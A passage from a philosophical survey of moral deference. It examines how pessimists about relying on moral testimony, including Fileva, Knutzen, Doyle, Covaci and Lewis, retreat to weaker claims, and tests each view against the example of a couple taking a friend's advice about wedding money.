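None of these shortfalls gives Tom and Sara a good reason to ignore their friend. A pessimist can agree, and accept that the couple did nothing wrong, but still object to moral deference as long as her view is weaker than the No Testimony principle.

### Five claims, from strongest to weakest

Pessimists often leave the strength of their claim unclear, and Covaci points out that a view can count as pessimist on one reading and optimist on another. The table lists five claims a pessimist might make.

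| Claim | What would refute it | What it implies about Tom and Sara |
|---|---|---|
| Mature adults may never defer | A case in which someone should defer | They shouldn't believe their friend |
| Something always counts against deferring | A case in which nothing does | They may believe her, but at some cost |
| Deferring is wrong unless a special reason justifies it | Innocent deference without a special reason | They do nothing wrong if they have such a reason |
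| Deferring is bad only as a habit | A harmless habit of deferring | They do nothing wrong by believing her once |
| Deferring is less than ideal | A case in which judging for oneself would be no better | It would have been better to see the answer themselves |

Enoch's war vote and Gillian's choice of device both refute the outright ban, but hardly anyone defends it. Hills can seem to, because she says normal adults have strong reasons not to trust moral testimony. But Knutzen notes that later in the same article she allows that a person sometimes has most reason to defer. In a passage Covaci quotes, Hills explains that doing the right thing is very important, so people who can't gain moral understanding should trust a reliable source. Hopkins likewise made an exception for cases where relying on others is unavoidable. Covaci finds it unclear whether either of them thinks anything still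 counts against deferring in these cases. If they think nothing does, they have given up the claim that something always counts against it.

Sreenivasan's Country Cousin is the best counterexample to that claim, though Lewis can appeal to defeaters. Covaci, herself a pessimist, gives another reason to doubt it. Pessimists usually say that deference keeps people from some ideal, such as virtue or authenticity, but no such ideal requires a perfect record. Following Susan Wolf, she adds that a person who lived up to moral ideals perfectly might have no time for anything else. A pessimist could fairly reply that a lie counts against the person who tells it, even if honest people occasionally lie. But the pessimist would then have to explain what is bad about a single act of deference, apart from its effect on character. The best candidate is that the act lacks moral worth, which each action either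 has or lacks.

The claim that deference is less than ideal is the hardest to refute. McShane's argument about friendship is one of the few that challenge it, because she thinks a willingness to defer is part of an ideal relationship.

Pessimists can also weaken their view by allowing people to revise a moral judgment because of what someone says, but never to form one on that basis. Lee and colleagues explore this view, but it doesn't accommodate Wedding, since Tom and Sara have no settled judgment to revise, and they form one because of what their friend says.

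### Guilty until proven innocent

Fileva thinks optimists have been attacking a claim that pessimists never needed to make. She assumes for the sake of argument that the counterexamples, including Enoch's, succeed, but denies that this refutes pessimism. She replaces the ban with two principles.

Presumption is the claim that "Moral deference is guilty until proven innocent", so a person needs a reason that makes it appropriate in the case at hand. Asymmetry is the further claim that there is no parallel presumption against leaving non-moral reasoning to someone else. Children and very drunk people easily overcome the presumption, and a sober adult can too when the stakes are high. Fileva allows that deferring may be appropriate, or even required, in many cases.

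Her example of the restaurant tip shows how the two principles work together. Convenience is a good enough reason to let a friend calculate the tip, but not to let the friend settle a moral question, because people expect you to try to answer that yourself first. Fileva makes the same point in reply to Groll and Decker, arguing that people expect a moral agent to be committed to thinking moral questions through, as well as to know what any normal adult knows.

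Someone who defers on a moral question for convenience and does nothing wrong would be a counterexample to Presumption. A diner who lets whoever has the pen decide on a fair split of the bill seems to be one, so Presumption probably needs an exception for trivial questions.

Tom and Sara are in a better position than the diner because they tried to answer their question and have good reason to distrust their own judgment about money they want. If this overcomes the presumption against deferring, then according to Presumption they have nothing to make up for, like a defendant who proves her innocence. If instead something always counts against deferring, they may be more like a man who breaks a promise for a good reason but still owes his friend a phone call.

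It is less clear how easily other people can overcome the presumption. High stakes are Fileva's main example of a good reason for an unimpaired adult to defer, and the stakes in Wedding are modest. If it is enough to have thought about the question, got stuck, and found a better judge, then almost everyone who takes advice meets that standard, and Presumption mainly rules out deference by people like Eleanor, who don't think further. If that isn't enough, Wedding may be a counterexample again.

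### Collective moral governance

Fileva thinks other pessimists have focused too narrowly on the individual deferrer and what she lacks. She explains the presumption against moral deference by the fact that people in Western societies generally treat the search for moral truth as a shared task, which she calls collective moral governance. They expect every adult without a serious cognitive impairment to take part, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics, and they regard this as a duty as well as a right. They discourage answers like "I believe the war is just because Beth told me" in order to encourage one another to take part. In physics, by contrast, nobody expects to get closer to the truth by asking everyone, so people leave the thinking to physicists.

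This explains why we accept unexplained intuitions more readily than deference, a difference that accounts based on understanding struggle to explain. If a conclusion strikes you as wrong and you can't say why, your reaction is still some evidence that there is a problem with it. You have used your own moral judgment, whereas someone who defers only repeats another person's. The explanation also lets Fileva reject McGrath's suggestion that the oddness of deference is evidence against moral facts, since people who search together for moral truth presumably think there is some.

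Fileva discusses a scene in Shakespeare's *Henry V* in which the king, in disguise, tells two soldiers, Williams and Bates, that his cause is just. Williams answers that this is more than they know. Bates adds that they needn't find out, because if the cause is wrong, their obedience to the king clears them of the crime. They are willing to fight for the king without taking anyone's word that he is right. Fileva thinks they still fail to do their part, which is to judge the war for themselves and object if they find it unjust.

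The soldiers' failure is a problem for her explanation, because they fail without deferring about the war at all. It also seems possible to do one's part and still defer. Tom could give everyone the benefit of his opinion by saying that asking his parents seems fair to him, and then believe his friend because she is a better judge. A committee can benefit from its members' independent opinions as long as they report them, whatever they believe afterwards.

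Not every community expects its members to take part in this way. Some religious believers consult a holy book or a religious authority, and Plato thought that everyone should listen to philosophers. In 1998 the philosopher John Kekes argued that morality has authorities, as medicine does, and that people can flourish by deferring to them. Fileva objects that people can lose their dignity by living this way. She quotes the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's wisdom for years and now can't even say that he made his own mistakes. She also argues that an authority may be selfish. Even the wisest person, she adds, can't properly take account of every perspective, so a society has a better chance of finding the truth if it consults everyone.

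Whether it does depends on how well people judge. The committee of eleven in the discussion of Enoch's vote did well because each member was right 70% of the time. If each were right only 45% of the time, and their mistakes were still independent, the majority would be right 37% of the time. A society that brings most people up with the same prejudice might do better to listen to a few dissenters.

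Perhaps not everyone needs to think about every question, either. Zhuang (2024) defends a division of moral labour. If Barney takes Lily's word about downloading films and spends the time he saves thinking about how to treat his employees, society may lose nothing. Collective moral governance requires enough people to think about each question, which is compatible with a lot of deference.

Her explanation also fits Eleanor's case better than Tom and Sara's, because whether to eat meat is a question for a whole society, while few people outside the two families have a stake in who pays for the wedding.

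### Knutzen's ideal of moral agency

Knutzen also defends a presumption against deference, but he bases it on reasons that still count when others outweigh them. He wants the presumption to apply to nearly every competent adult on nearly every moral question, so he doesn't think moral understanding can supply these reasons. Understanding is hard to achieve, and if the reason not to defer depended on your chance of achieving it, people with less education or intelligence would generally have less reason to think for themselves.

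Knutzen looks for its source in how adults teach children about morality. When Johnny hits Suzy, his parents tell him to stop, but they also ask how he would feel if she hit him, because they want him eventually to see the reasons for himself. Knutzen identifies four values behind this ideal.

One is being able to justify your moral commitments to other people. Suppose Tammy holds her view about eating meat only because Sam, who is thoughtful, told her it was right. If someone challenges her, she can probably think of arguments for it, but they won't be her reasons for holding it.

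Independent thinking also helps a community correct its moral norms, because someone who has only copied a conclusion has no reasoning of her own to contribute. The same is true in science, but Knutzen argues that most people can't contribute to science, whereas ordinary adults can make subtle moral distinctions.

A further value is taking part in morality as an insider. Knutzen imagines an institution that makes everybody hop on one foot at the bus stop and ostracises anyone who refuses. Its members could follow the rule perfectly without any idea why they should. Moral norms also bind everyone and carry serious penalties, so he thinks it is better for people to see the point of them.

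Finally, people use their existing moral beliefs to work out new cases. Someone who got those beliefs by deferring has the answers but not the explanations that connect them, so she will find it harder to work out new cases.

Occasional deference does little damage to any of these, especially if the person thinks about the question later. So Knutzen could accept Tom and Sara believing their friend now and working out the reasons after the wedding. He also makes allowances for people who can't reflect well or have more important things to do.

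These are good reasons to keep thinking, but weaker reasons not to believe a friend in the meantime. If Tammy suspended judgment instead of believing Sam, she would be no better at explaining what is right or wrong about eating meat. Knutzen objects most to deferring for years, and Tammy could avoid that by thinking about the question next week.

### Motivation that testimony can't justify

In *Internalism and pessimism* (2019), Casey Doyle bases a presumption against moral deference on a different idea, motivational internalism. This is the view that moral beliefs necessarily come with some motivation. For example, if you sincerely believe that you ought to visit your grandmother, you must be at least slightly moved to go. Doyle accepts that testimony may give people moral knowledge, but argues that it can't warrant motivational states such as moral emotions. Eleanor's belief about meat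 might then be justified, but her friend's word wouldn't justify the feelings that come with it. The presumption is defeasible, meaning that other considerations can defeat it.

The explanation extends beyond testimony. Doyle (2020) argues in *Remembering what is right* that relying on memory for a moral belief is objectionable for a similar reason. Suppose you remember concluding years ago that it is wrong to read a teenager's diary, but you have forgotten why and the idea no longer bothers you. Your memory may support the belief that it is wrong without giving you any grounds for feeling guilty about it. Howell's man with moral amnesia is in much the same position.

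Many philosophers reject motivational internalism because it seems possible for a severely depressed person to believe that she ought to help someone and not be moved at all. Wodak's argument that testimony can justify disapproval also counts against Doyle's claim about moral emotions.

Wedding raises a further difficulty. Tom and Sara already want to be fair, so once they believe that asking for the money would be unfair, they have a good motive not to ask, just as a patient who wants to get rid of a headache has a good motive to take the aspirin a doctor recommends. Doyle could say that they should be moved by what Tom's brothers would lose, not by unfairness in general. But the couple can find that motive later, and it is hard to see why they should doubt their friend in the meantime.

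### When deferring becomes a habit

Covaci thinks pessimists should stop arguing about single cases. She discusses Mogensen's example of Danielle, who asks a reliable friend whether a war is just and, without thinking it through herself, joins a protest because the friend says the war is immoral. We can learn little about deference itself from this case, because if Danielle is lazy, we may be reacting to her laziness, and if she cares about the war and can't work out the answer, her deference seems fine.

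Covaci describes a man called John, who is kind and considerate and tries to do the right thing, but who defers quite often. Sometimes he asks what is morally relevant, sometimes how to weigh it, and once in a while he adopts a reliable friend's verdict. He isn't lazy or deeply ignorant, and he isn't to blame for needing help. Covaci thinks each occasion may be innocent but something is not quite right about the pattern.

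Her explanation depends on the value of practical deliberation, which is working out what to do by finding the relevant considerations, imagining the options and weighing them up.

1. It is pro tanto bad to interfere with something valuable.
2. It is valuable to exercise and develop your capacity for practical deliberation.
3. Repeated moral deference interferes with this.
4. So repeated moral deference is pro tanto bad.

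The capacity is useful because a good adviser won't always be available. Covaci thinks it also matters for its own sake. She imagines a pill that would give you the same answers as deliberation without your having to think, and expects many people would refuse it. By deliberating, people work out what they value, such as what they want a friendship to be, and the pill would deprive them of this part of their lives.

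To support premise 3, she compares deliberation to playing the piano, which nobody learns by listening to other people. She cites research suggesting that musicians and chess players need around ten years of deliberate practice to become experts, and that people who stop solving crosswords get worse at them. She acknowledges that more research may be needed to show that moral deliberation deteriorates in the same way.

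But people can defer often and still practise. Tom and Sara deliberated before they asked their friend, and so could John. If he thinks hard about every question and defers only when he gets stuck, he may lose very little. He may even improve, as Sliwa expects a trainee to do by asking about difficult X-rays. Covaci credits Sliwa with the objection that people may need to defer in order to calibrate their own judgment, and replies that they can compare their answers with an expert's without adopting the expert's. They can, but a trainee who accepts a correction only once she can see it for herself may learn slowly.

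It is also unclear how much deference is too much. Covaci says that a person has deferred too often when she has deferred enough to compromise her capacity for deliberation. This makes it true by definition that deferring too often is harmful, and leaves open whether people who regularly take advice ever reach that point. If John faces 200 difficult moral questions a year and defers on twenty, he still has 180 to practise on. Brick's 2024 experiments don't settle the matter, because their questions were about a single act of deference.

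On this view Tom and Sara did nothing wrong by believing their friend about the wedding. They might be doing something bad if they also asked her about the honeymoon, the deposit on the flat and every later decision about family money, and never tried to work out the answers themselves. Rude is the only one of Sliwa's four cases that involves a habit. Anna relies on her friend whenever she can't tell whether she is being rude. This seems harmless, but perhaps partly because the question is about etiquette.

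### The Incompatibility Challenge

In 2020 Lewis raised a problem for pessimists that doesn't depend on counterexamples. Most pessimists say that deference is incompatible with something valuable, such as moral understanding, but they usually show only that deferring doesn't provide it. Eleanor can believe her friend that eating meat is wrong and later come to understand why. Once she believes it is wrong, it makes sense for her to find out why.

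Lewis concludes that the lack of understanding shows only that deference is less than ideal. He classifies this view as a moderate form of optimism, because someone can accept it and still deny that there is even a pro tanto reason not to defer. Pessimists have to show that deferring puts a person in a bad position, not just that it fails to put her in a good one. He calls this the Incompatibility Challenge.

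Covaci's argument has the right form to meet it, since she thinks repeated deference damages a capacity. Lewis's answer applies to a single case and depends on what people do with their moral beliefs after forming them. He argues that you shouldn't flatly assert that something is wrong unless you understand why well enough to explain it to another mature person. Mona Simion had proposed that you must actually give an explanation suited to the context, which Lewis thinks is too strict. He imagines a slave owner's son who understands why slavery is wrong and tells his father that it clearly is. The son has done nothing improper by not adding an explanation.

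If Eleanor tells her dinner guests that eating meat is wrong, she breaks Lewis's rule. She also misleads them, because people normally assume that someone who makes a moral claim has judged the matter for herself. Lewis thinks many of her guests wouldn't give her claim any weight if they knew she couldn't explain it. By hiding this, she exerts too much control over what they believe.

So far this objection applies to what Eleanor says, not to what she believes. Lewis connects the two by arguing that anyone who fully believes a claim is disposed to assert it in suitable circumstances. So if Eleanor defers, she becomes disposed to assert something she shouldn't. She may resist, but she may also forget where the belief came from, or have a good moral reason to speak up, such as preventing someone from acting badly. Lewis thinks these risks together give her a pro tanto reason not to defer.

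This meets the challenge, but the reason seems weak. Eleanor can tell her guests that a friend she trusts thinks eating meat is wrong and that she believes her. Lewis agrees that this would be a better way to put it. If Tom's brother asks whether he should request money for his own wedding, Sara can likewise say that a friend advised them against asking. She may one day forget to mention the friend, but that is a small risk compared with treating Tom's family unfairly now.

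Lewis's rule may also exclude too much. Most people can't explain why it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, but it seems fine for them to say so. Lewis could adopt a weaker rule he mentions, which requires only that speakers have used their own moral judgment. But then it is harder to see why a friend's reliable judgment is a worse basis for an assertion than an unexplained intuition.

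### Does the retreat save pessimism?

Pessimists can deny that they have retreated. Hills allowed exceptions in 2009, three years before Sliwa's article, and a norm can matter even if it has exceptions, just as promises matter even though people should sometimes break them. The weaker claims also have practical consequences. If Knutzen is right, Tom and Sara should think about their friend's answer after the wedding, and if Fileva is right, Eleanor should have tried harder to work out an answer herself before she accepted her friend's.

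Reisner and Van Weelden describe a "pro tanto problem". It is easy to make a plausible case that there is some reason not to defer, but much harder to show that this reason ever makes not deferring better overall. Covaci answers that the debate began with whether our unease is justified, and that a pro tanto reason could justify it. Not deferring also seems better in some cases, such as that of the brother who wonders whether he owes you an apology.

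Optimists can reply that pessimists who retreat to these weaker views have conceded the optimists' main point. Sliwa used cases of ordinary people taking a friend's advice to argue against a principle that allows no exceptions. If Presumption allows Tom and Sara to defer, or if only habitual deference is bad, then she is right that the principle is false. On several of the weaker views, the fault also seems to lie in something other than deferring, such as not trying first or not thinking about the question later, and optimists never defended either.

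Covaci concedes the most, because she also objects to habitual deference about art and what is good for one's own life. Sliwa made a similar point about Maria, saying that her reliance on her husband would be just as bad if it concerned clothes and meals.

Fileva concedes less, since Asymmetry directly contradicts Sliwa's view that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. To decide between them, we would need a case in which someone could work out the answer to a moral question that is neither trivial nor hotly disputed, but asks a reliable friend because it is easier. Fileva has to say that this person does something wrong that she wouldn't be doing if she asked about an equally important non-moral fact.
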